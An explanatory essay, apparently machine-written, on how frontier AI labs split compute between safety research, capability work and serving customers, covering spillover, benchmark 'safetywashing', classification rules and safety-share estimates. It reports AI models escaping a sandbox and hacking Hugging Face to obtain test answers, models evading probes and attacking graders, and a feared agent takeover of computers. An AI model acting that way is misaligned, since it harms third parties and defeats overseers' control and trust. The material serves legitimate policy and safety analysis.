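# Dividing resources between AI safety research and a lead in capability

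## What is being divided, and why both sides have a claim

A small number of companies, known as frontier labs, make the most capable AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They depend on compute, the processing power of the chips that train, test and run AI models. Each lab has to decide how much of its compute goes into making models more capable, how much into finding out how models work and keeping them from causing harm, and how much into serving the customers who pay for both. It makes the same decision about its researchers' time and its money. Even people who agree that advanced AI is dangerous disagree about how to divide these resources. A lab that neglects safety may build something it cannot control, but if it puts so much into safety that it falls behind, it may have little say in what others build.

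A lab can get more chips over a year or so. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used around 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the leading labs together probably used less than half, so there is more to buy or rent. Within a month, though, a lab's supply is more or less fixed, and a chip that is training the next model cannot also run experiments on the last one. The decision also recurs. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI reassessed its internal compute budget every quarter.

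### Three uses for the same chips

Capability research is work that makes AI models able to do more. A team might try a new training method on a small model, find that it works, and then use weeks of chip time to train a large model the same way. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) also counts making and filtering training data as capability research, along with running a lab's own models as assistants in any of this work.

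Safety research is work whose main result is a better understanding of AI systems or a lower chance that they cause harm. In April 2026 Anthropic published an example in which nine copies of its AI, Claude, worked in parallel on an open-ended safety problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings. According to The Next Web, in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, they used about $18,000 of compute over 800 hours of combined running time and closed 97 percent of the performance gap that the task measured. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent in a week.

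The third use is serving customers. When someone asks a chatbot to check a contract, or a coding agent to fix a program, chips in a data centre run the model to produce the answer. The revenue helps pay for the other two uses. Some of these exchanges are also used for training, so serving customers overlaps with capability research. Some compute goes to automatic monitors that check for misuse, and some chips sit idle.

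Compute is scarce even before any goes to safety research. In April 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company would not have enough compute for its top two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems. It had already given up video generation. He said that deciding who gets the chips was becoming more painful. A safety team at such a company competes for compute with projects that customers are waiting for.

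"Understanding" an AI system covers several kinds of work, and an incident from the summer of 2026 helps to explain them. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and reached the open internet through a previously unknown software flaw. The models then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

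A researcher who wants to prevent a repeat can test behaviour by putting models into many such environments and counting how often they break out. These tests only cover situations somebody thought to set up, so she might also examine the numerical activity inside the model that produces its actions, looking for signs that it can distinguish a test from real use. Or she might study how training shapes models by training several small ones with different rewards and seeing which of them learn to attack the grader instead of doing the task. All of this requires chips, and much of it requires access to the model itself.

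Developers also give up performance, time or money to make a system safer. Researchers call this loss the safety tax, and it doesn't appear in any research budget. Larsen and Dean's example is avoiding "neuralese", a way for a model to reason in internal numbers that people cannot read. A model that reasons in readable text is easier to check but may use its compute less efficiently. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, imagine labs agreeing on safer algorithms that need ten times the compute for the same result. Much safety research consists of looking for ways to get the same protection with a smaller tax.

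A funder faces the same choice with grants instead of chips. A foundation can support, for example, a team that builds better models for medicine, or it can support METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do and what risks they pose. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though the labs give it access to their models and free use of them. Donations partly pay for METR's independence, which a lab could not provide by funding the work itself.

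Governments can subsidise data centres to stay ahead of another country or pay for public safety testing, and they can write rules that change what labs do with their own chips. In a September 2026 letter (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lead lawmakers behind three American state laws on frontier AI safety wrote that labs were rushing to build highly capable systems before solving the problems of alignment (getting an AI to pursue what its developers intend) and safety. They called on the labs to work together on slowing down. Federal officials had already intervened on individual models. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls.

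### The case for safety research

The basic argument is that if a system could do irreversible harm, people must know how to control it before anyone switches it on. In *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper on threats to humanity's survival, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed the futility of trial and error among the features that set such threats apart. Engineers learned to build safe aircraft partly by studying crashes, but that method works only if people survive to learn from the failure.

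In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues that developers need enough time at each stage of development to make sure that the AIs they build in the next stage won't destroy humanity. On this view, safety research has to keep pace with capability research and is never finished in advance. A lab that doubles the speed of its capability research therefore halves the time available for safety research at every stage.

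To some extent, a lab can get safety answers sooner by spending more. If the nine copies of Claude ran at the same time throughout, their 800 hours of work took less than four days. But that task had a score, so an agent could tell at once whether an idea had worked. Other work is harder to speed up. Researchers often can't design the second experiment until they have seen the result of the first, and some failures only show up after many people have used a model for a while. Outside review also takes weeks. For one of two reports that METR released in November 2026, its staff analysed internal data that Anthropic supplied over about eleven weeks. Carlsmith thinks that handing alignment research to AIs would help a great deal, because human researchers are scarce and slow, but that the time available would still matter even if AIs did nearly all of it.

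The value of slowing down also depends on when it happens. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that it made little sense in 2023, because the models of that period were too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models a "gold mine" and believes that an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Without a slowdown, he worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, might be able to take over computers across the internet. These are one executive's judgements, and he offers no model to support them. His point that weak models teach little about dangerous ones is hard to dismiss, however,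 and it leads to the case for a lead in capability.

### The case for a lead

If safety researchers learn most from the newest models, someone who cares about safety has to work where those models are built. Outsiders need an invitation from the lab. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's own safety staff can use such evidence without needing permission to publish it. Still, a lab in second place has models nearly as useful to study as the leader's, so access is a stronger reason to be near the front than to be first.

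A lead also brings influence over norms. When a leading lab adopts a practice and keeps selling its products, it gives regulators and rivals a working example, which makes it harder to argue that companies can't afford the practice. A university could propose the same practice but couldn't provide that commercial example. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the sort of continuing access that employees have, and he wants governments to require the same of its competitors. He calls this kind of competition over safety a "race to the top".

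Time is another resource to divide. A lab that is six months ahead can, in principle, stop for most of six months to work on safety without anyone overtaking it, while a lab that is level with its rivals would fall behind if it did the same.

The most influential argument inside the labs is probably about who will build the technology first if they hold back. Amodei writes that declining to build it either deprives people of its benefits or places it in the hands of authoritarian powers. The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude* reports Anthropic's warning that a slowdown by one company could reduce overall safety if less cautious developers carry on. This argument requires the leader to be more careful than whoever would replace it, which every lab is tempted to believe about itself. The Hugging Face incident happened at one of the leading companies, and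 Amodei acknowledges that similar, less severe incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

Critics of the case for a lead also object that staying ahead speeds up everyone. Followers can train their own models on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation), or steal models and methods outright. Lifland and colleagues rely on both mechanisms when they argue that slowing American labs would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less to copy. Anthropic gave the objection some support when it told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Rivalry also speeds up everyone, even without copying. Carlsmith points out that if every lab races to gain a lead it can later use for safety, none of them may end up with much of one. The leader might still be only three months ahead, while dangerous systems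 arrive a year sooner.

Defenders of a lead can answer that the rivals would have advanced anyway. That may be true, but it matters how much of the rivals' speed comes from the leader. If most of it does, a careful lab at the front is using up the time it hopes to protect, but if little does, holding back would mostly just lose the lab its lead.

### Changing the order of arrival

Bostrom's 2002 paper offers a way to consider both claims together. He believed that nobody can reliably stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and that a single breach of a ban on some technologies could be fatal. But people can affect how fast technologies develop and, to some extent, which comes first. He proposed slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them, which he called differential technological development. In biology, this means promoting vaccines, drugs,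 sensors and protective gear while delaying biological weapons. For nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had the means of attack. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he applied the idea to AI, where it favours progress on controlling a very capable system ahead of progress on building one.

The idea implies that a lab dividing its chips should focus on the gap between the arrival of a dangerous system and the arrival of the means to control it, rather than on the speed of research. Suppose the system is four years away and the means of controlling it are five years away. Research that brings both forward by a year still leaves a year of exposure. Moving chips from capability research to safety research narrows the gap by delaying the system and bringing forward the means of controlling it.

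The 2002 paper also offers some support for seeking a lead in capability. Bostrom regarded developments that help attack and defence equally as neutral, unless they came from "countries we identify as responsible", whose added superiority he welcomed. The argument for a lead in AI is similar and has the same weakness, since much depends on who "we" are. He even included superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, because he thought it would help against other threats such as nanotechnology, while its own dangers would have to be faced at some point anyway.

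### Why the question became pressing in 2026

During 2026, AI took over a growing share of the work of building AI. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). In November, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help. People inside the labs had already begun to talk about pacing that summer.

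Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, defines pacing as intervening to delay when AIs of a given capability level are developed. Amodei uses the term more loosely to mean that companies should take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outsiders confirming that they do. He says explicitly that training need not halt. A lab can pace itself without doing more safety research, for example by moving chips from capability research to serving customers.

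The term spread through "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on July 28, 2026. thezvi reprints the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* and counts 1,224 signatures from employees of frontier labs, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories wrote that AI development might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

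One signatory, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, gave as a reason that researchers can check whether an AI behaves well but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters."

By one count, the signatories made up about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped to shape its language. The letter is good evidence that senior people at rival firms share a worry, but weaker evidence of what they would give up.

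Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, thought the wording far too soft. He doubts that security measures or oversight would help once AI systems were improving themselves in earnest, so he thinks gaining time is worthwhile only if people use it to avoid building such systems. thezvi defends the vagueness as necessary to get so many signatures, and argues that the labs invest so little in safety that, even without a treaty, each could shift resources there now, on its own, and benefit commercially.

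## Deciding which work counts as safety

To judge whether a lab gives enough compute to safety, someone must first decide which of its projects count as safety work. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* listed compute allocation as one of three measures the public could use to follow AI development. A good deal of work makes models both safer and more capable, so two honest analysts could report very different safety shares from the same logs.

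Spillover is a gain in capability from safety work, or a gain in safety from capability work. For example, a more capable model makes fewer careless mistakes, though it can also do more damage if misused. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide aimed mainly at capability researchers, presents this overlap as an advantage and suggests projects that advance both. But the overlap makes it harder to decide how to split resources, because the same hour of chip time could count as either safety or capability work.

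Spillover also affects how early a lab can safely commit to a division of its compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Under the constant-share rules Gan tested, the lab loses little by committing to a share before anyone knows how well safety research will work, unless safety work also advances capability.

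### Training on human feedback

The best-known case of spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People pick the better of two answers from a model. A second model learns from these choices to predict what people will prefer, and the developer then trains the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Alignment researchers liked the method because people only have to recognise good behaviour, rather than write down a formula for "helpful" or "honest".

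Companies came to like it for much the same reason. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The small model was better at doing what users asked, though it contained no more knowledge than GPT-3. By 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all used the method in their chatbots.

This raises the question of whether safety researchers helped to start the race they were worried about. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, stands by that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He had believed since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to align an AI is for people to judge its actions and train it on their judgements. He also expected simple versions to fail in some cases, such as when people can't tell a good action from a bad one, and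 he saw getting the basic method to work as a step towards studying those failures.

He thinks the effect on capability was small. Training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well at the time, and the companies would have adopted human feedback once it mattered commercially. He argues that the team behind ChatGPT, led by John Schulman, had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded and would have developed human feedback or something equally good without the earlier alignment work. He adds that holding back a useful technique can cause problems later, because people underestimate what AI can do and progress is more abrupt when they find out.

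Critics responded in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. One argued that imitation was a worse method than human feedback, and that ChatGPT had drawn more money into AI than any other product, so crediting it with $10 billion of investment "isn't that crazy". A defender replied that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were far weaker than GPT-3.5. Someone in the thread guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion. On those figures, the $10 billion is 2 to 5 percent of one year's investment, and only part of it would be due to human feedback rather than the stronger model. The critics' case looks stronger if early excitement led to larger investments in later years, which a one-year figure leaves out, but nobody in the exchange had a way to measure that.

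The argument that others would have done it anyway also has a problem, because safety researchers could then have left the job to them and worked on the problems that human feedback doesn't solve. Christiano answers that his group started before the method had commercial value, so the research happened earlier than it otherwise would have. But during those early years, companies could also learn from the published results. Anyone who discounts the harm because it would have happened anyway has to discount the benefit for the same reason.

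Christiano wants alignment research to address real alignment problems, and he doesn't claim that progress in human feedback is automatically progress in alignment. By his standard, a project that uses human feedback to study what happens when the human judges are wrong could count as alignment research, while one that uses the same technique to make a chatbot more pleasant might not.

### Publishing interpretability research

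Interpretability research examines what happens inside a model to find out why it behaves as it does. The findings may also advance capability, since engineers who understand a machine can often improve it. Interpretability may therefore not be a purer case of safety work than human feedback, even though looking at a model doesn't change it.

In at least one documented case, interpretability research has contributed to capability research. Interpretability researchers at Anthropic had described "induction heads", parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. If a surname followed "Professor" earlier in a text, an induction head helps the model predict the same surname when "Professor" appears again. In 2022 a group based at Stanford was looking for a replacement for attention, the mechanism that lets a model relate each word to earlier ones, that needed less computation. The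 group tested existing replacements on small artificial tasks based on this sort of pattern. The replacements did badly, so the group designed a new component, H3, that could do the tasks. A small model combining H3 with a little attention predicted text slightly better than a standard model of similar size.

The H3 paper alarmed some people in AI safety, which partly prompted *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, which considers whether interpretability findings could raise capability faster than they improve alignment. It concludes that there is no general answer and researchers should weigh how readily each finding would help capability and alignment. Under that test, publishing a technique for detecting deception would be easy to justify, but publishing a basic discovery about how models store and retrieve information would be harder to justify because it immediately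 suggests new designs to try.

A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* saw no need for special caution about publishing interpretability work. The commenter thought it might be reasonable to hold back any result that a researcher strongly suspects advances capability, but doubted that interpretability was especially likely to produce such results. H3 fits this view fairly well. Interpretability gave its designers a useful test, but they still had to invent the component, and most clever changes to model design end up losing to the standard design with more compute.

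Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, makes a stronger claim for the field's practical value, crediting the close study of attention with "numerous fundamental improvements" to models. Researchers noticed, for example, that language models direct a surprising amount of attention to the first few words of a text, even when those words carry little meaning. Systems that keep these words in memory can generate text stably well past the length at which they would otherwise break down. Potts offers this as a defence of interpretability, but it also supports those who worry about publishing such research. But much of the work he cites is informal analysis by people who wanted better models, so it is better evidence that understanding models helps capability than that safety teams are giving others the means to improve it.

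*Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe* (Cameron D., 2026) argues that an outsider's published idea may be new to engineers at the labs. Questions about how intelligence works have so many parts and plausible lines of attack that even a large group of experts will have left some unexplored. Some researchers think publication is harmless because the engineers have already considered anything an outsider could suggest, a view Cameron D. once found persuasive. Cameron D. does not know what to do about the risk. One compromise is to share sensitive findings only within a network of people who have promised not to use them to advance capabilities, but this also slows safety research because fewer people can check or build on the results.

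Interpretability also has uses that fit neither heading. Amodei mentions explaining decisions when the law requires it, and studying biology, where models predict DNA and protein data well using patterns that scientists don't yet understand. A lab could pay for the same research as safety work, product development or science. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to solving practical problems on the way to safe advanced AI. This probably makes the safety benefits of its work easier to check, but may also bring the work closer to the ordinary debugging that product teams need.

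### Measuring the overlap

Both disputes rest largely on intuitions about what a technique will lead to. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace these intuitions with a measurement. They asked whether the models that do well on safety benchmarks (standard scored tests) are simply the models that do well on everything.

"Safetywashing" first gave each model a capability score based on a dozen benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language. It put the results in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, then rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more because of its units. It used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most. If B is the rescaled table and PC₁ the list of weights,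 the capability score of model i is (B · PC₁)ᵢ. For chat models, this score captured 70.8 percent of the variation across all the benchmarks. Among the examples listed in the paper, Mixtral 8x22B scored highest, at 4.85, and a tiny version of Qwen scored −7.56.

Then they compared the rankings of 26 chat models by capability score and by each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings match, and one around zero means they are unrelated. They called any correlation below 40 percent low. They ran a second comparison with training compute, which they could find or estimate for 21 of the models.

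Researchers used MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations, to test alignment with human preferences. Its scores had a correlation of 78.7 percent with capability and 79.8 percent with compute. For Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models, the correlations were 62.1 and 61.5 percent. A lab could therefore raise its "alignment" scores by training a larger model. People prefer clever answers, so a test of whether they like a model's answers is partly a test of cleverness. This complicates the distinction that defenders of human feedback draw between what a model can do and how well people can direct it.

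Other safety benchmarks gave mixed results. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and ETHICS, which tests knowledge of moral norms, correlated strongly with capability. Most measures of bias did not, and neither did resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions. More capable models scored as less safe on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons. The choice of metric could matter more than the topic. Calibration, for example, is whether a model is right as often as its stated confidence implies. A calibration score that also rewards accuracy correlated strongly with capability, while one that measures only calibration hardly did.

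Ren and colleagues gave the average correlation between two capability benchmarks, 67.5 percent, for comparison. This comparison makes the alignment tests look more like capability tests than they are. A combined score contains less noise than any single test, so benchmarks correlate better with it than with each other. The combined score captured 70.8 percent of the variation, so a typical capability benchmark must have correlated with it at roughly 84 percent. MT-Bench's correlation is close to that, while Chatbot Arena's is well below it.

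The method is also limited because it classifies benchmarks rather than the projects a lab has to classify. A safety team could find a way to make models more truthful without making them more capable, even though truthfulness and capability usually rise together. The researchers also point out that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good. Their result is most useful as a warning that a lab citing a rising score as proof of safety work should also show how much that score rises with capability alone. They called the practice of passing off capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing", a word that has since become an accusation about motives.

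The models in that study are now far behind the frontier, and the correlations may have changed. More recent discussion is about whether the tests work at all. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, hosted nearly 200 people from labs, universities and governments. Its summary, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), describes models learning to evade probes that read their internal activity, tests that use a fraction of the compute available in real use, and benchmarks on which models have overtaken the experts who grade their answers. A benchmark can have all of these problems even if it is free of spillover.

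Some new safety benchmarks overlap with capability almost by design. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) wants more tests of how well AI can do safety research, such as finding hidden flaws in a model or training a small one to resist jailbreaks. Labs already measure and improve AI's ability to do capability research in this way, and frmsaul wants its ability to do safety research to keep up. A model that gets better at these safety tasks will very likely get better at research in general.

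### Counting by kind of activity

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want governments or companies to be able to limit the compute that goes into improving AI. For that, they need a definition that still works when a company would rather not comply.

The definition is meant to meet three aims. A large cut in the compute that falls under it should slow AI progress substantially. This should hold even when companies rename or rearrange their work to escape the definition. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capability.

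Counting everything an AI company does as capability work would meet all three aims. Westover and Sheffield acknowledge this, but they think companies should be able to use the rest of their compute to improve safety, and that giving outsiders access to models spreads both power and information about what the models can do. So they exclude some activities from the capability total, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If the boundaries prove too hard to police, they would drop one or both exemptions and count that work in the total.

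They would much rather count a harmless project as capability work than exempt one that speeds up AI development. When capability work is limited, a misclassified safety project uses some of the company's allowance, and the loss is no larger than the project. A loophole can grow beyond the project that first used it. If a certain kind of training is exempt because it usually serves safety, every company has a reason to describe more of its training that way, and the limit may stop having any effect. They also treat work that uses very little compute as negligible, which avoids many disputes.

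The older method classifies work as safety if the people doing it mean to make AI safer. This is easy to apply inside a lab that trusts its staff, and it matches how teams describe themselves. It fails the second aim badly, because a company can change a project's stated purpose without changing the project. It would also have counted all of Christiano's work on human feedback as safety, regardless of its consequences.

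Larsen and Dean classify compute by the effect of the work it supports. They define capability compute as compute with any positive effect on capability, even if the work also helps safety. Taken literally, this would exempt almost no research, since nearly any insight into a model could help somebody improve it. However, their category for other research includes work with "minimal" side effects on capability. They accept that the line is hard to draw and say its exact position matters little so long as a lab can't get large capability gains from the exempt compute. The two proposals appeared on the same day and are not fully independent, as Larsen commented on drafts of the other one.

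Another drawback of sorting work by its effects is that the effects come later. When Anthropic's researchers described induction heads, nobody could have recorded that the work would help to design H3. Someone has to classify chip time when a lab uses it, so in practice sorting by effect means sorting by a forecast, possibly one made by the lab's own staff.

### Four projects

Four hypothetical projects show how much the choice of rule matters. In the first, a lab's alignment team uses human feedback to make its next flagship model more honest and better at following instructions. In the second, two researchers study how a small model retrieves facts. In the third, the lab trains its best model on hundreds of safety research tasks like those frmsaul describes. In the fourth, engineers adapt a finished model to answer complaints for a bank, without changing the general model everyone else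 uses.

| Project | By intent | By effect | By Westover and Sheffield's approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback on a flagship model | Safety | Capability | Capability |
| Study of fact retrieval in a small model | Safety | Unclear until others use the findings | Negligible, because it uses little compute |
| Training on safety research tasks | Safety | Capability | Probably capability |
| Complaints assistant for a bank | Product | Not capability | Probably exempt as narrow product development |

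If projects are sorted by intent, the lab has three safety projects. Under either of the other rules it has at most one, which accounts for very little in the compute figures. The bank's assistant does nothing for safety, but there is no reason to restrict it under a policy meant to slow AI progress, so the category of work that isn't capability is wider than safety.

The small study causes the most argument about publication but hardly matters to a compute limit. The flagship model and the safety research tasks matter much more to a compute limit because they use a lot of chips. The rules also disagree most about these two, since both have a sincere safety purpose but would probably make the model more useful for building the next one.

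### What a strict rule costs

The obvious objection to a strict rule is that it discourages this kind of safety work. Suppose a regulator lets a lab use 20 percent of its compute on capability. The lab uses 17 percent for ordinary capability research and wants to use another 5 percent to train its model on safety research tasks. If the training counts as capability work, the total is 22 percent and the lab has to cut something. Under pressure from rivals, it will probably cut the safety tasks, because ordinary capability research gives it more capability per chip. According to frmsaul, the labs' main strategy for alignment is to have AIs help with safety research, so the rule would make that strategy harder to pursue.

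Westover and Sheffield's reasons for erring on the strict side answer this objection. The rule doesn't ban the training, but the lab has to fit it within its capability allowance. If the regulator exempted it, the lab could put another 10 percent of its compute into "safety research training", end up with a model that is better at research in general, and use that model to build the next one. The lab can also count training and use separately. Under Larsen and Dean's categories, running an existing model on safety research counts as safety compute if it has no significant capability side effects, so only improving the model has to come out of the capability allowance. A regulator who thinks this still restricts safety research too much could raise the limit slightly, which is easier to monitor than an exemption that requires judging each project.

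This reply is convincing for research that uses existing or small models, but weaker for safety work that involves building large models differently, such as training a full-scale model to reason in text that people can read. Such work needs a lot of compute, and its results may well improve capability. If much of the most valuable safety research is like this, a strict rule will hold some of it back, and deciding how much to hold back requires the same forecasts that Christiano and his critics couldn't agree on.

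The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, would reverse the default. It proposes specifying which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and setting a threshold for each. Policy would encourage a lab to move resources out of one of these activities only when the lab crossed the threshold for it. Those resources would go either to spreading AI's benefits or to making further automation safer. Most mixed safety work would then not need to be classified. However, the regulator would have to identify the dangerous activities in advance, whereas under Westover and Sheffield's definition a new kind of research counts as capability work until someone shows that it belongs in an exempt category.

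## Counting what goes to safety now

People who agree on what counts as safety work can still arrive at very different totals, depending on whether they count compute, money, people or publications. Teams inside a lab compete for compute, and its use is logged. But a count of compute gives almost no weight to a researcher who thinks about a problem for a month and then tests her idea in an afternoon. A count of spending includes her salary, though company accounts seldom separate safety from other research. A headcount includes her month of thinking, but it counts her the same whether she has ten thousand chips or none. Anyone can count publications without a lab's permission, but the total leaves out research the lab doesn't publish.

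### One week of compute at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that safety work had used about 6 percent of its research and development compute in the week of July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The compute total excludes chips that serve customers. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic as saying that it counts compute because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and so could help with a future slowdown.

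An automatic classifier sorted the work into categories. Park's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean account of the figures, lists what an outsider would need in order to check them: the category definitions and a chance to rerun the classifier on a random sample of the work. If training a flagship model on human feedback made up half of the 6 percent, for instance, a definition of safety work that excluded it would cut the figure to 3 percent.

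Accounts of the same publication disagree about what a second number, 12 percent, measures. EconoTimes says it is the share of research and development compute that went to AI-driven research. Park says it is safety's share of the compute within AI-driven research. If Park is right, safety gets twice as large a share in AI-driven research as it does overall, which would fit a lab that hopes to hand much of its alignment research to AIs. On EconoTimes' reading, the number doesn't measure safety work. EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents. Anthropic would have to measure that share to limit it, which slightly favours EconoTimes' reading.

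A week is a short time to measure this. If safety teams use 6 of a lab's 100 research chips and the lab adds 50 more for a large training run, safety's share falls to 4 percent, although no safety researcher has lost a chip. Anthropic also did the counting itself, though it plans to have outside evaluators monitor the numbers. It expects them to change if labs coordinate on pacing.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so safety's share of compute doesn't directly measure effort. The experiment in which copies of Claude worked on a safety problem used only about $18,000 of compute, which supports this. But Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so findings from small models may still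 need expensive tests at full scale.

Large training runs also explain only a small part of the gap, because safety research competes mostly with other research for resources. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only 9.6 percent of it went to the final training of released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and other development work. If the same ratio held at Anthropic, leaving out the final runs would raise safety's share from 6 percent to about 6.6 percent.

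The 6 percent may also leave out protection that isn't research. Anthropic's monitors check what its AI agents are about to do, and of more than a billion actions in August 2026, they blocked about one in 47,000. Such monitors also need chips. In a made-up example of a compute disclosure, Larsen and Dean assign 4 percent of all compute to monitors that check for misuse and another 4 percent to non-capability research. Counting those monitors as safety, along with the research, doubles the total.

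### What company accounts add

Epoch AI has broken down spending at Anthropic and at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. The amounts below are in millions of dollars. The last row is research compute divided by the sum of the two compute rows.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
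|---|---|---|---|
| All expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Research and development compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute that serves customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Research share of compute | 60% | 79% | 95% |

The Anthropic column is less certain than the others, and Epoch AI calls its estimates there "somewhat speculative". It based them on press reports of Anthropic's own projections, including a gross margin of 40 percent. That margin means 60 cents of each dollar of revenue went on providing the service, and Epoch AI treats all 60 cents as compute for customers.

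None of the three columns has a line for safety, but the accounts give a sense of how much money 6 percent could be. Six percent of $4.1 billion is $246 million, enough to repeat the $18,000 experiment more than 13,000 times. A share that looks small next to capability research can still be a lot of money for a university or a charity.

### From research compute to all compute

The 6 percent is safety's share of research compute. Safety's share of all the compute a lab runs, including the chips that serve customers, is that figure multiplied by research's share of the total. If research takes 65 percent of all compute, safety's share is 0.06 × 0.65 = 0.039, or about 4 percent.

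The 65 percent is an assumption, and Anthropic's growth in 2026 makes it doubtful. R&D World, drawing on *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that the company expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, more than double the first quarter's, and an operating profit of about $559 million, which implies costs of about $10.3 billion. If Anthropic still spent 60 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers, that took $6.5 billion and left $3.8 billion for research compute, salaries and everything else. Even if the whole $3.8 billion went to research compute, research would have had only 37 percent of all compute. If serving customers took only 40 cents per dollar, research would have had at most 58 percent.

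| Assumption | Research share of all compute | Safety share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2026, 60 cents per dollar to serve customers | At most 37% | At most 2.2% |
| Second quarter of 2026, 40 cents per dollar to serve customers | At most 58% | At most 3.5% |
| Epoch AI's figures for 2025 | 60% | 3.6% |
| Working assumption | 65% | 3.9% |
| Larsen and Dean's example | 68% | 4.1% |

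The first two rows are the closest in time to the week Anthropic measured, which came two weeks after the second quarter ended. They are based on a projection, but they suggest that 4 percent was too high for the summer of 2026 and that the true figure was probably between 2 and 3.5 percent. All the rows except the last also use spending as a proxy for chip time. Denain and Wu warn that experiments waste more of the chip time a company pays for, through failed jobs and waiting between runs.

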